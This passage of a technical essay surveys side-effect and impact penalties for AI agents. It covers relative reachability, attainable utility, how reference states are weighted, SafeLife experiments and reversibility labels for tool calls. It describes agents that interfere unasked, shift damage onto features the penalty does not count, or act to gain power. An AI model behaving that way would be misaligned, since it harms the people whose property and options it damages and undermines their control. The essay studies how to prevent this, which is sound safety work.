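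But only the weights solve the problem he posed. Lowering β for the fire also reduces the penalty for destroying everything else on the robot's route, including the bath water.

Michael Cohen, another researcher, suggested that an attainable utility penalty might sort the buckets correctly without information about human preferences. He argued that, for most goals, an agent that spills the water and then refills the bucket with the same salt mixture is about as well off as before, even though the atoms are different. If the mixture is expensive to recreate, spilling it sets the agent back by roughly that cost on every goal the mixture was useful for. If the mixture isn't useful for much, spilling it affects few goals. The penalty would therefore be high for the industrial water and low for the ordinary water. Cohen was "very unsure" that attainable utility works in this intuitive way.

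If Cohen's argument works, it handles the industrial bucket, since a carefully prepared mixture is useful for many purposes. It doesn't handle the bath water, because the argument is based on usefulness and the widow's attachment is not. The bath water is useful for almost nothing, and by Cohen's premise the particular atoms make no difference to most goals, so the penalty for spilling it would be as low as for the ordinary bucket.

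It also transfers poorly to relative reachability, which has no term for the reward an agent would have to give up to make a repair. Krakovna and colleagues list this among their open problems, noting that discounting reflects only the time a repair takes. If the robot could restore the salts in one step, but only by giving up a lot of reward, the formula would still treat the spill as almost fully reversible.

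A commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that the difference lies in later consequences. If the water will go into a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are slightly wrong, spilling it has huge effects, even though the bucket looks like any other today. One could detect this by tracking large, predictable flows of energy, without asking what anyone wants. Armstrong answered that people's idea of "the same" doesn't follow such physical measures. Purple-tinted alcohol is a fine replacement if any liquid will do, but nothing can replace the husband's bath water. Hobson's test, like Cohen's, works for water with an industrial use but not for water with sentimental value.

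Turner rejected the framing. He agreed that it is very hard to work out from the world what would count as a minimal effect on people, but said that attainable utility doesn't attempt it. In his view the purpose of an impact measure is to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, which doesn't depend on molecules or literal reversibility. As for the bucket, he argued that kicking it would disturb most of the goals in the penalty, so a reasonably farsighted agent would walk around it, which does no harm. Armstrong accepted this for the pool but not in general, because in other cases the robot will have to kick the equivalent of the bucket to be of any use.

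Krakovna thought the talk of molecules distracted from the real objection, which she put as a dilemma. If Turner's measure uses information about preferences to choose its reward functions, he and Armstrong agree. If it doesn't, it may give the same penalty for a treasured bucket and a worthless one. Turner had claimed that his measure doesn't depend on how the designer describes the world. Krakovna answered that this holds only among descriptions that can express what people value, and that nobody can be sure of having such a description without information about values. Turner called her summary cogent and said there was a deeper disagreement about what needed doing.

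Turner (2019) explained the disagreement a few weeks later in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He argues that researchers, himself included, had gone wrong by asking how different two states of the world are. They should have asked why people find some events a big deal. An event has to change something physically to matter, but most physical changes don't matter. To show how easily a rule about the state of the world goes wrong, he gave himself three minutes to list cases that the idea "impact means changing the identity of objects" gets wrong. His list includes losing one's keys, failing a critical exam and going blind.

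This criticism of uniform weights is more radical than the one based on the bucket. It implies that a sum over states measures the wrong thing, and that adjusting the weights would only be a patch. In practice the two positions are closer. Turner notes that his theory works with any description of the world that can represent what a person cares about, and that a description which treats everything as one state would be useless. That is close to Krakovna's condition, since someone has to choose the description with human concerns in mind or arrive at a suitable one by luck.

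### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah had made a broader claim in discussions of Turner's work. He said an impact measure should be objective (not dependent on human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophic plan) and useful (so that an AI system could still do things people need), but he believed that no measure could be all three. He called this his current belief and said he had neither proved it nor given an argument strong enough to convince everyone.

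Any two of the requirements are easy to combine. In Shah's example of an objective and safe measure, an agent can earn at most 1 and earns 0 by doing nothing, so a penalty of 2 on every other action guarantees that it does nothing. A penalty of 0 is objective and leaves the agent as useful as it was, but adds no safety. A penalty based on a complete and correct account of human values could be both safe and useful, but it would require solving the problem that impact measures were supposed to avoid.

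Shah's conflict holds exactly in the room example, because swapping the labels "full of gas" and "welded shut" leaves every rule of the room unchanged. A calculation that uses only the rules must therefore give both acts the same penalty. This applies to relative reachability with uniform weights and to the average loss over random reward functions, although a small sample of functions might favour one act by chance. Suppose the owner wants a robot that would refuse to fill the room with gas even for 4 units of reward. The penalty is 0.67β, so β must be at least 6, and at that strength the robot won't weld the valve for 4 units either.

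The room is only one case, and its symmetry is artificial. Real catastrophes might nearly always leave some trace that a value-agnostic calculation can detect, such as a machine gaining a great deal of power. Turner's answers to Shah rest largely on this hope. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact and said he had yet to see one. Shah had imagined a world in which people cared very much that no machine should ever beat them at the board game Go. Building such a machine would change little in the physical world but would be a catastrophe for those people. The example shows that an outcome can be terrible by some people's values without much physical impact, but not that this is true of the catastrophes actual people fear.

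The valve suggests a different kind of counterexample, in which both the disaster and the remedy have a large impact. Another participant in the discussion suggested that this could happen in the real world, where people may want AI systems to help them enforce agreements, improve institutions and get through a period of very rapid change. Success would transform the world about as much as failure would, so it is hard to see how the size of the impact could distinguish them.

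Turner also pointed out that nobody had named a goal that his method made impossible. At most, it ruled out certain ways of reaching a goal. Shah "weakly" proposed designing a robot to care for elderly people, but he couldn't show that the method would fail on it. Turner advised caution about claims that cover every possible impact measure, because one person, working for two months, had overcome problems that had looked impossible. Shah then softened his position, but he still found the argument compelling enough that anyone who proposed an impact measure should explain why the argument didn't apply to it.

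Turner observed that people are more likely to switch an agent off if they dislike what it is doing. Being switched off would change what the agent can attain, so actions that people dislike carry a higher penalty, even though nobody has told the agent what people value. Shah liked this feature but didn't think it refuted his argument, because the method becomes less objective the more it relies on approval. He also doubted that approval would cover enough cases. For example, the agent might be unable to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth without exceeding its limits, however much people wanted it to.

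Some later evidence favours Turner. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested an attainable utility penalty in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid change according to simple rules. The agent was penalized for changes in its ability to pursue a single randomly generated reward function. It still completed its task and avoided many side effects, with only a modest overhead. So a value-agnostic penalty can prevent a good deal of damage and still leave the agent useful, at least in worlds of this kind. But Shah's second requirement is that the penalty prevent any catastrophic plan, which is much harder than avoiding many side effects. The penalty also used one random goal, so the result doesn't test equal weights on states.

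Krakovna said on AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to Shah. The host had illustrated it with a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all of the next year's weather and an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the world enormously, but people object only to the second. This example is less persuasive than the bucket because the agent can foresee only one of the effects, and foresight has nothing to do with values. Krakovna also mentioned the bucket, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it as an example. Her agreement is a notable concession because she is the lead author of a method with uniform weights, but it is a considered opinion and adds no proof to Shah's.

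She didn't think much was lost by this. If a penalty has to contain some information about preferences, designing one could become as hard as teaching an AI system human values in general. But she tentatively suggested that a separate penalty might still make the agent's objective easier for people to interpret, because one identifiable part of it would specify that the agent should have a low impact. Matthew Barnett gave another reason in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, arguing that an agent that pursues slightly wrong values as its main goal might cause a catastrophe, whereas slightly wrong values in the penalty seem much less likely to.

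Setting the weights may also require only modest information. Armstrong argued that a low-impact agent needs only part of human preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact. In the room, welding gets a smaller penalty than opening the valve as soon as the welded states weigh more in total than the gas-filled ones. Two owners could disagree completely about the vase's value and still give the robot the same answer about the gas.

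## Choosing which states and features to count

The bluntest way to give the gas-filled states less weight than the welded ones is to take them off the list.

A designer can shorten the list by dropping states that nobody wants to keep available, or by merging states that differ only in ways nobody cares about. A dropped state has a weight of 0, so the robot can lose access to it without a penalty. Merged states become one entry, which stays reachable as long as the robot can get to any of them. In the calculations below, the remaining entries share the weight equally unless stated otherwise, so the weights still add up to 1.

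### Dropping and merging in the room

Dropping the 8 gas-filled states leaves 16. Breaking the vase makes half of them unreachable, so its penalty is still 0.5. Welding the valve makes the 8 states with an openable valve unreachable, so its penalty is also 0.5. Opening the valve makes all 16 unreachable, for a penalty of 1. Opening the valve now has twice the penalty of welding it, but welding, which prevents the disaster, has the same penalty as breaking the vase.

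Suppose the designer instead keeps the gas-filled states and merges each openable state with the welded state that has the same vase and position, because people don't care why the air is clean. This also leaves 16 entries. Welding removes the 8 entries with gas, opening the valve removes the 8 with clean air, and breaking the vase removes the 8 with an intact vase, so all three penalties are 0.5.

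Doing both leaves 8 entries, all with clean air. Welding removes none of them and opening the valve removes all of them.

| Reference list | Entries | Break vase | Weld valve | Fill room with gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 24 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gas states dropped | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Openable and welded merged | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

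With the last list and β just above 4, the robot does not fill the room with gas to gain 4 units of reward, and it leaves the vase intact when the shortcut is worth 2. It also welds the rattling valve without penalty. No value of β could produce all of this behavior with uniform weights on all 24 states.

Merging also solves the shard problem. If every pattern of shards belongs to one entry, "broken", the penalty for the vase returns to 0.5 and the penalty for the gas to 0.67, whether or not the robot can choose the pattern. Merging all scuff patterns on the floor likewise keeps the penalty for the vase at 0.5 after ten scuffs.

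The designer should merge states only in the list, not in the robot's model of the world. Suppose a door to another room can be closed or welded shut, and nobody cares which for its own sake. If the designer merges the two states only in the list, a robot that welds the door still gets a penalty for losing access to the other room. If the model merges them too, the robot expects to be able to go through the welded door, so the penalty disappears.

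### The costs of leaving states out

A penalty can't protect anything in states that have no weight. Once the room is full of gas, all 8 entries on the list are out of reach, so nothing the robot does afterwards can add to the penalty. Even breaking the vase adds nothing, whereas it would add 4/24, or about 0.17, with uniform weights on all the states.

This drawback grows as the designer drops more states, even if it might seem small in a room that is already ruined. Suppose the designer also drops the states with a broken vase, since nobody wants those either. Four states remain on the list, all with clean air and an intact vase. Breaking the vase now has a penalty of 1, after which the robot can fill the room with gas at no further penalty. A designer who drops everything people dislike ends up close to the older penalty on losing the starting state, with the same "what the hell effect".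 A mediocre state therefore belongs on the list if people would still want to avoid something worse, as they would in a room with clean air and a broken vase.

Leaving out a feature can even be worse than having no penalty, because an agent that maximizes reward minus penalty will tend to shift damage to features the penalty doesn't count. Suppose the robot can save time by squeezing past either the vase or a painting, and will ruin whichever it passes. If the list distinguishes the conditions of the vase but not those of the painting, the penalty is 0.5β for ruining the vase and 0 for ruining the painting. The robot will go past the painting even if the route past the vase is slightly faster. With no penalty, it would have taken the faster route and left the painting alone.

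A designer might go further and give the gas-filled states a negative weight. Suppose the 8 entries with clean air have a combined weight of 1 and the 8 with gas have a combined weight of −0.5. Welding the valve then has a penalty of −0.5, which is a reward. At β = 4 the robot earns 2 units for welding the valve, so it will interrupt any task to do it if the interruption loses less than 2 units. The penalty for breaking the vase also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25, because breaking it also rules out the gas-filled states with an intact vase, which have negative weight.

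Rewarding unrequested benefits has some merit. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide as it works. They think it should do so, whereas an ordinary impact penalty would discourage it. But a robot that welds the valve unasked is interfering if the owner might want to use it. On AXRP, Krakovna tentatively proposed a test for interference: an agent with no task reward should do best by doing nothing. Non-negative weights pass this test in a deterministic world with an inaction baseline, because doing nothing has a penalty of exactly 0 and no action can have a lower penalty. The negative weight fails it, because welding earns 2 and doing nothing earns 0.

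### Samples, sets and coarse descriptions

Krakovna and colleagues suggested calculating relative reachability over a set of representative states because checking every pair of states is practical only in gridworlds. The agent could, for instance, learn a separate policy for reaching each of several distinct states. Using only this set also changes the weights, since every state outside it has a weight of 0.

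If the sample is random, the penalty is right on average but can still miss particular losses. With five states drawn at random from the room's 24, there is about a 2% chance that none has an intact vase. But if an action cuts off one state in a hundred, a random sample of 100 states has a 37% chance of including none of the states it cuts off. Small, specific losses are the easiest to miss, and the loss of a treasured object may be one of them.

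Choosing distinct states instead of random ones works like merging. In the version of the room with nine concentrations of gas, the penalty for opening the valve was only 0.18. If one representative stands for all nine, the penalty returns to 0.67. But someone has to decide that the nine concentrations don't count as distinct, and a method that selects states the agent can tell apart might keep them all.

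Krakovna also said on AXRP that the penalty could use the reachability of sets of states instead of single states, which is how the merged entries above work. Her criterion was that the description defining the sets should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the things people's reward function depends on. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description needs to include colour, but it can ignore the positions of the vase's molecules if nobody's preferences depend on them. She hoped a description like this might make separate weights unnecessary.

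In the room example, suppose the owner cares only whether the vase is intact and whether the air is clean. The coarsest description that captures this has four states, with the vase intact or broken and the air clean or filled with gas. Breaking the vase, welding the valve and filling the room with gas each make two of the four states unreachable, so all three get a penalty of 0.5. A description that meets Krakovna's criterion exactly therefore still fails to separate the disaster from the remedy, because it distinguishes clean air from gas without including which the owner prefers, or by how much. Breaking an heirloom would also get the same penalty as breaking a cheap ornament, as long as the owner cared at all about each.

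One example doesn't show how often this matters. A good description would remove the absurd results caused by shards and scuffs, and it may be enough if every irreversible change is roughly equally bad. But if people strongly want to avoid some of the states on the list, the designer also needs unequal weights, even if that only means setting some weights to zero and keeping the rest equal.

A description can also be too coarse. In the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, the controller is rewarded according to the production rate and penalized according to the mass of waste released compared with an idle plant. Some reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen, and others produce poison. The penalty is the same for a kilogram of either, so the controller may choose a toxic reaction because it produces slightly less waste. Adjusting the penalty strength doesn't help, since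 a high penalty makes the controller shut the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

It is less clear where a suitable description would come from. Krakovna suggested training an agent on household tasks and using the features its neural network learns, such as which objects are present and their colour. Combinations of these features would define the reference states. She had not tried to implement this. Writing about feature descriptions in general, Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict the world better. The designer would then lose control over how detailed the description is, and in a penalty like Krakovna's the weights would change with the level of detail.

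The discussion of Armstrong's bucket of water produced two other suggestions. Michael Cohen proposed finding high-level features that people seem to be optimizing simple functions of, and penalizing irreversible changes in those features. Donald Hobson proposed choosing features that help predict what will happen next, a criterion that doesn't refer to people. The average speed of the sand in a shaken box is a good feature by this standard, and a scrambled code calculated from the position of one atom is a bad one. But Hobson noted that the crystal structure of a rock also qualifies, because it predicts the rock's structure next year. A permanent pattern of shards would qualify for the same reason, so his criterion would keep states with different shard patterns separate, even though they are among the states that most need merging.

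### Whether anyone can know that the description is good enough

Turner thought this search unnecessary. In his view, relative reachability needs a description of the world, a measure of how much states differ, and a decision about which states matter, whereas attainable utility needs only goals defined on what the agent observes. He gave the example of choosing between rotating an unreachable shell of distant stars by 180 degrees and ruining the planet except for what the person choosing needs to survive. Relative reachability gives rotating the stars the maximum penalty, because every state with the stars in their old positions becomes unreachable. Ruining the planet is obviously worse when judged by what people can still achieve.

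Merging fixes the example, because if all arrangements of the shell belong to one entry, turning it incurs no penalty. Rohin Shah made a similar point in reply to Turner. He agreed that goals usually depend on a few aspects of the world while reachability depends on all of them, but thought that describing states by features would give relative reachability much the same advantage. Turner's objection is still fair against the unmerged list, and someone has to decide that the arrangements of the stars don't matter before they can be merged.

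Krakovna tried to state precisely the claim that attainable utility doesn't depend on the description. A description is reward-consistent if it distinguishes any two situations that people value differently. The coarsest reward-consistent description might record whether the room contains a vase but not the vase's colour. If the designer adds colour, the goal of having a vase in the room is as attainable as before, so a penalty based on that goal doesn't change. A penalty based on single states does change, because there are now more states, but a penalty based on the set of all states with a vase doesn't.

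The stability depends on choosing the goals before adding colour to the description. If the designer draws random goals from the finer description, blue vases will score higher than green ones under some of them, and repainting a vase will affect the penalty. On this analysis, attainable utility and reachability of sets are both stable if the designer starts from the coarsest reward-consistent description, but neither gives the designer a way to find it.

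Krakovna used this to argue, in the discussion of Armstrong's post, that a value-agnostic designer can't be sure their description is good enough. Turner's argument that the agent would walk around the bucket doesn't address this, because it is about how the agent behaves in one case, not how the designer could tell whether the description is adequate.

In a later exchange, Turner explained that he saw two purposes for impact measures, stopping very capable systems from seizing power and preventing ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He cared mainly about the first, and expected that a clean solution to it, if one exists, would not require information about what the objects in the world mean to people. He agreed that a full solution to the second would require this information. People's views about running over cats and pigeons depend on their values, and a vase broken on the other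 side of the planet might not affect the agent's own options. Krakovna said she also wanted to use as little of this information as possible, but doubted that designers could do without it. She thought an agent might learn much of it without explicit human input, and that it could be included in the penalty as weights on states, such as those in which the cats and pigeons are alive.

The two therefore agreed more about vases and valves than their earlier exchanges suggest. Turner also regarded reachability weighted by how much people care as his own theory with unnecessary steps added. That may be right as an explanation of why events matter to people, but a designer who doesn't have people's goals in a usable form still needs a substitute, such as a list of states with rough weights.

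### One learned goal instead of a list

Turner and colleagues tried a very different substitute in SafeLife, a set of worlds based on the Game of Life. These worlds have billions of possible states, too many to list. Even drawing random goals over everything the agent could observe, as in their earlier gridworlds, would have required far too much training. So they replaced the list with a single goal that a neural network derived from the agent's observations.

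The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells around itself. It can move, create or destroy a neighbouring living cell, or do nothing. Its task is either to build grey patterns in marked areas or to remove red cells. The worlds also contain green patterns, which the task reward ignores but the researchers wanted the agent to leave alone. They measured side effects as the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to this score.

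Training had three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random and collected images of what it saw. The researchers used these to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the image from it. Here the code was a single number, and this number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
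3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with a penalty for any change in how much of the auxiliary reward it could obtain, compared with doing nothing. The penalty strength rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

On one task the agent trained for an extra million steps, and on another it began in simpler worlds. The researchers generally used four sets of eight worlds per task and five random seeds for each set. They tested each agent in the worlds where it had trained. The comparison below is with an agent that used the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

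| Task | Task reward | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simpler penalty weighted all cells equally, penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value. It led to fewer side effects than the learned penalty, both when the agent removed red cells and when it built among many green ones, but the agent got less reward. Nothing in those worlds changed by itself, so counting changed cells came close to measuring the damage directly. In the worlds where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually got no reward.

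It is hard to say what the single number measured. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct images, so its code tends to capture whatever varies most across its training images, which here came from random exploration. Nothing in that training marked green patterns as important. In effect, the penalty merged all observations that received the same number and counted a change only if it affected how high a number the agent could reach. In the vase room, a number that tracked only the robot's position would leave the vase unprotected.

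Turner and colleagues suspected that the choice of goal might not matter much, because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve at once. Their control experiment gave this idea mixed support. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random formula for turning each image into a number, the penalty reduced side effects only slightly on three of the tasks. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the paper describes the random formula's performance as extremely poor, but also reports that it matched the learned penalty on reward and cut side effects by 48%. The autoencoder still did better on most tasks, so something about what it learned seems to have helped.

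The results for larger numbers of goals are more puzzling. The researchers varied the number in the easy building task, where an agent without a penalty earned 31.4 and had a side-effect score of 4.25:

| Auxiliary goals | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With four goals, the agent did less of its task and more damage than with one, and with eight it almost stopped working. This shouldn't happen if each extra goal simply protects more of what people might value. The researchers had expected more goals to help, as they had in gridworlds, and could not explain the result. They also suggested that the penalty might be helping the agent learn its task faster, which would explain some of the good performance without any connection to side effects.

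The benefit was smaller when the agent met a new world in every episode. The best setting there, a code of 16 numbers, reduced the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.95 with almost no loss of reward. The green patterns were common and fragile, and interfering with them was the only side effect the researchers scored, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned code would capture a rare but very important object.

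### Features and tool effects in recent work

Some recent methods weight features of the world instead of complete states. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables without disturbing the rest. Its penalty measures how far each variable has moved from its starting value. Variables the skill is meant to change have a weight of 0. Every other variable has a weight of λ divided by its range, so each can contribute at most λ, whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000.

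This prevents a variable with many values from dominating the sum, but it treats a full change in any variable as equally serious. Giving the target variable zero weight is also risky. If the robot's skill is to control the valve, the valve is the target variable, so there is no penalty for filling the room with gas or welding the valve shut.

For agents based on language models, the unit is usually a tool call, which is a request to software to do something such as send an email or cancel an order. Because nobody can list the states of the world that follow from every possible call, developers label calls by what it would take to undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses four classes: actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions the agent can only compensate for with some loss, and actions nothing can compensate for. It concludes that the only way to reduce the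 loss from changing course is to change the tools, for example by adding a function that compensates for an earlier action.

*POLAR* (2026) uses a map of how tools relate to one another to score actions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that are easier to undo. An action with an exact inverse receives a base weight w. An action the agent can only compensate for scores w(1 − l), where l is a weight for the kind of loss that remains. If w is 1 and l is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Effects outside the system and irreversible uses of a resource score 0. The loss weights let a designer treat some imperfect repairs as worse than others, but they don't distinguish between actions that nobody can repair. If the valve were a tool, opening it and welding it would both score 0.

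*Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent and reports that POLAR blocks calls whose score falls below a threshold. The paper's own system uses a registry of declared reversibility classes. A fixed procedure classifies each call from its record and arguments without using a language model, so the same call always gets the same class. People still need judgement to write and review the records, much as a designer does to choose reference states.

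*Small agents should know what their tools do* shows how much judgement it can take to label a tool's effects. Each tool in its simulated office declares which resources it reads and changes, and whether its effect is destructive. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, so a list of the mailbox's contents would show nothing lost. But the paper classes it as destructive, because the recipients have read the message and the sender can't take that back. The agent has to ask the user before any destructive call. Small models learned to ask before using the destructive tools in their training data, but asked much less often with unfamiliar ones. The training had not shown them the labels, and they had learned to associate asking with the names of particular tools.

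## Weighting states by likely future tasks

A designer may find it easier to guess what people will ask for next than to judge how much each state of the world matters. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use such guesses to define side effects. They argue side effects matter because somebody may later want another task done in the same place. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't later put flowers in the vase.

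### Two tasks in a row

The method assumes that the agent will do two tasks, one after the other. The current task can have any reward function. The next task is unknown, and it starts from whatever state the agent has left behind, because nobody resets the room in between. Each possible next task i has a probability F(i) and consists of reaching one goal state for a reward of 1. During the current task, the agent also receives an extra reward:

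r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

V_i(s) is how well the agent could expect to do on task i starting from state s. The reward for reaching the goal is multiplied by γ for each step it takes, so V_i(s) is the reachability of the goal state from s. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. This treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any step and the next one begins.

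Krakovna and colleagues gave every goal state the same probability, 1/|S|. They expected such simple goals to cover a wide variety of tasks. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

On its own, this reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere, for example by taking the sushi away from the person eating it. Under the paper's definition, an agent has an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some course of action earns more than the default, such as doing nothing.

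Changing the task probabilities removes this incentive only in extreme cases. For example, in a world with two states, A and B, suppose that doing nothing moves the agent from A to B permanently, but the agent can act to stay in A, which keeps both states within reach. If p is the probability that the next task needs A, staying gives more reward whenever p > (1 − γ)(1 − p). When γ is 0.99, this holds for any p above about 1%.

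The paper's solution is to add a hypothetical reference agent. The default policy runs from the start of the episode for as many steps as the real agent has taken, and the reference agent begins the next task from the state this produces. Both agents head for the same goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent earns the reward only when both have arrived, so the value of task i becomes

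V_i = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where N is the number of steps the real agent needs and N′ the number the reference agent needs. After the person has eaten the sushi, the reference agent can never reach a goal that involves it. N′ is then infinite, and the real agent gains nothing by saving the plate. The paper proves that in a deterministic world no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy does.

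### Why a task's probability is a weight

In a deterministic world N and N′ are fixed numbers. Since γ is below 1, raising it to the larger of the two gives the smaller of γ^N and γ^N′. Writing P(g) for the probability that the next task has goal g, the value of future tasks is

V_future = Σ_g P(g) min(R(current; g), R(baseline; g))

If the agent had done nothing, its current state would be the baseline, and the value would be Σ_g P(g) R(baseline; g). The agent's actions have therefore cost

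Σ_g P(g) [R(baseline; g) − min(R(current; g), R(baseline; g))]

For any two numbers, a − min(a, b) = max(a − b, 0). If b is the smaller, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both are 0. The cost is therefore

Σ_g P(g) max(R(baseline; g) − R(current; g), 0)

This is relative reachability with w_g = P(g), so the weight on each state is the probability that a future task will require it. Using uniform weights therefore means assuming that people are equally likely to ask for each state. In the room example, that would mean one task in three requires a room full of gas.

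The reward and the penalty lead to the same behaviour only if the agent can't influence the baseline. It can't influence a baseline of inaction from the start, but its earlier actions help determine the stepwise baseline. An agent that takes the sushi off the belt keeps sushi tasks available in every later stepwise baseline and earns more reward for doing so. A designer who prefers the stepwise baseline should therefore use the penalty rather than the reward.

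The two versions also differ in whether the total penalty depends on the task's length. Suppose the agent causes a permanent loss d at the first of 21 steps, with γ at 0.99 and a baseline of inaction from the start. If relative reachability subtracts βd at every step, the discounted total is about 19βd. With the factor D, the total is exactly βd however long the task takes. Relative reachability therefore adds an incentive to finish quickly that is unrelated to side effects.

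The equivalence fails when outcomes are random. Suppose that an attempt at the next task succeeds half the time from the baseline state, and that discounting is negligible. If the real agent has done nothing, both agents start from the same state but their outcomes are independent, so both succeed only a quarter of the time. The task is then worth 0.25, which is 0.25 less than the baseline's reachability of 0.5, although relative reachability would show no loss. If the real agent could guarantee its own success in advance, the value would rise to 0.5. That gives it a reason to change things its current task doesn't involve, which is the interference that the reference agent was meant to prevent.

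Krakovna and colleagues left this case to later work. As a fix, they consider making random events turn out the same way for both agents, so that if a visitor was going to knock over the vase anyway, it breaks in both histories. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but nobody can replay the same random events in a real room.

### Experiments with equally likely tasks

The experiments compared the future-task reward with no extra reward and with the older approach, which rewards only the ability to return to the start. Two of the gridworlds were new, adapted from the puzzle game Sokoban. In these, the agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in its way. Coins disappear when collected, so the task requires an irreversible action. The agent can save time by pushing the boxes against walls, where they get stuck.

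The agent estimated its future-task reward from a sample of 10 goals. One version stored exact values in a table. The other used a small neural network to estimate how reachable a goal is from a given state. The results below are per-episode averages over the last 1,000 episodes, from 10 runs of each exact agent and 50 of each network agent. The Sushi column counts acts of interference, and the others count side effects.

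| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

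The agent rewarded for being able to return to the start did no better than an ordinary agent wherever the task made returning impossible. The exact future-task agent with a baseline made no mistakes in the four worlds where it could run. The network was less reliable, but with three coins it prevented about two thirds of the side effects. Adding the baseline changed only the interference results.

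The experiments were designed with all goals equally likely, so they don't show whether better predictions of future tasks would lead to better behaviour. The network agent's goals were probably not quite uniform, though. It drew them from a stored set of 100 states, and each time it encountered a state outside the set, that state had a 1% chance of replacing one inside. States the agent visited often were more likely to be in the set, so the weights partly depended on its own behaviour.

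### Predicting tasks in the room

Suppose the room's owner expects 70% of later tasks to need an intact vase and clean air, 30% to need a broken vase and clean air, perhaps to make a mosaic from the pieces, and none to need gas. The robot's position and the valve's condition don't matter for these tasks, so each goal is a set of states, like the merged entries above.

| Robot's action | Intact vase, clean air (0.7) | Broken vase, clean air (0.3) | Penalty |
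|---|---|---|---|
| Break vase | Lost | Available | 0.7 |
| Weld valve | Available | Available | 0 |
| Fill room with gas | Lost | Lost | 1 |

As with the list of 8 clean-air entries, a β just above 4 protects both the vase and the air, and the robot can weld the valve without a penalty. The owner only has to specify that nobody will ask for gas, and doesn't have to label it as bad.

Better predictions of future tasks would change the penalties. Most requests to a household robot wouldn't involve the vase. If half of all tasks needed only clean air, and the other half were divided as before, the penalty for breaking the vase would fall to 0.35, while the penalty for gas would stay at 1. If one task in ten needed a valve that still opens, welding it shut would have a penalty of 0.1.

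The predictions also have to describe what people would want if the robot had done nothing. People don't ask for flowers to be put in a broken vase, so a robot that learned the probabilities from requests made after the vase broke would conclude that the vase had never mattered much.

### Likely tasks and important tasks

Weighting states only by the likelihood of future tasks ignores how much each task matters. Suppose a defibrillator hangs on the wall, and the robot can save a little time by squeezing past and ruining it. One task in a thousand will be to fetch the defibrillator for someone whose heart has stopped. Under this weighting, the penalty for ruining it is 0.001. At β = 5, the robot will ruin it to gain anything worth more than 0.005 units of reward.

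A better weight multiplies the two factors:

w_g ∝ P(g) · v(g)

where v(g) is how much it would matter if the robot couldn't do task g. Suppose failing to fetch the defibrillator would be 1,000 times as bad as failing at an ordinary task. Its product is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and the ordinary tasks have a combined product of 0.999. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the defibrillator's weight is about 0.5, and ruining it at β = 5 costs the robot 2.5 units. The scaling also halves every other weight. The penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.7 to about 0.35, so β now has to exceed 5.7 to protect the vase from a short cut worth 2.

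Krakovna and colleagues gave every future task a reward of 1, which makes all of them equally important. Giving task i a reward of v_i instead would have the same effect on the sum as multiplying its probability by v_i.

The two stop being interchangeable when the agent estimates the sum from a sample. A task with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 1% chance of being among 10 randomly chosen tasks. If the task's importance is in the reward, the agent will usually compute no penalty for ruining the defibrillator and occasionally a very large one. Drawing tasks in proportion to P(g)·v(g) avoids this, because the defibrillator task then appears in half of the draws.

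Some things are valuable even though no likely task involves them. The widow in Armstrong's example will probably never ask a robot to do anything with the bucket of her husband's bath water, so a forecast of her requests gives the bucket a weight of almost 0. The designer can invent a task such as "leave the bucket as it is", but then the weight comes from knowing what the widow values, not from predicting what she will request.

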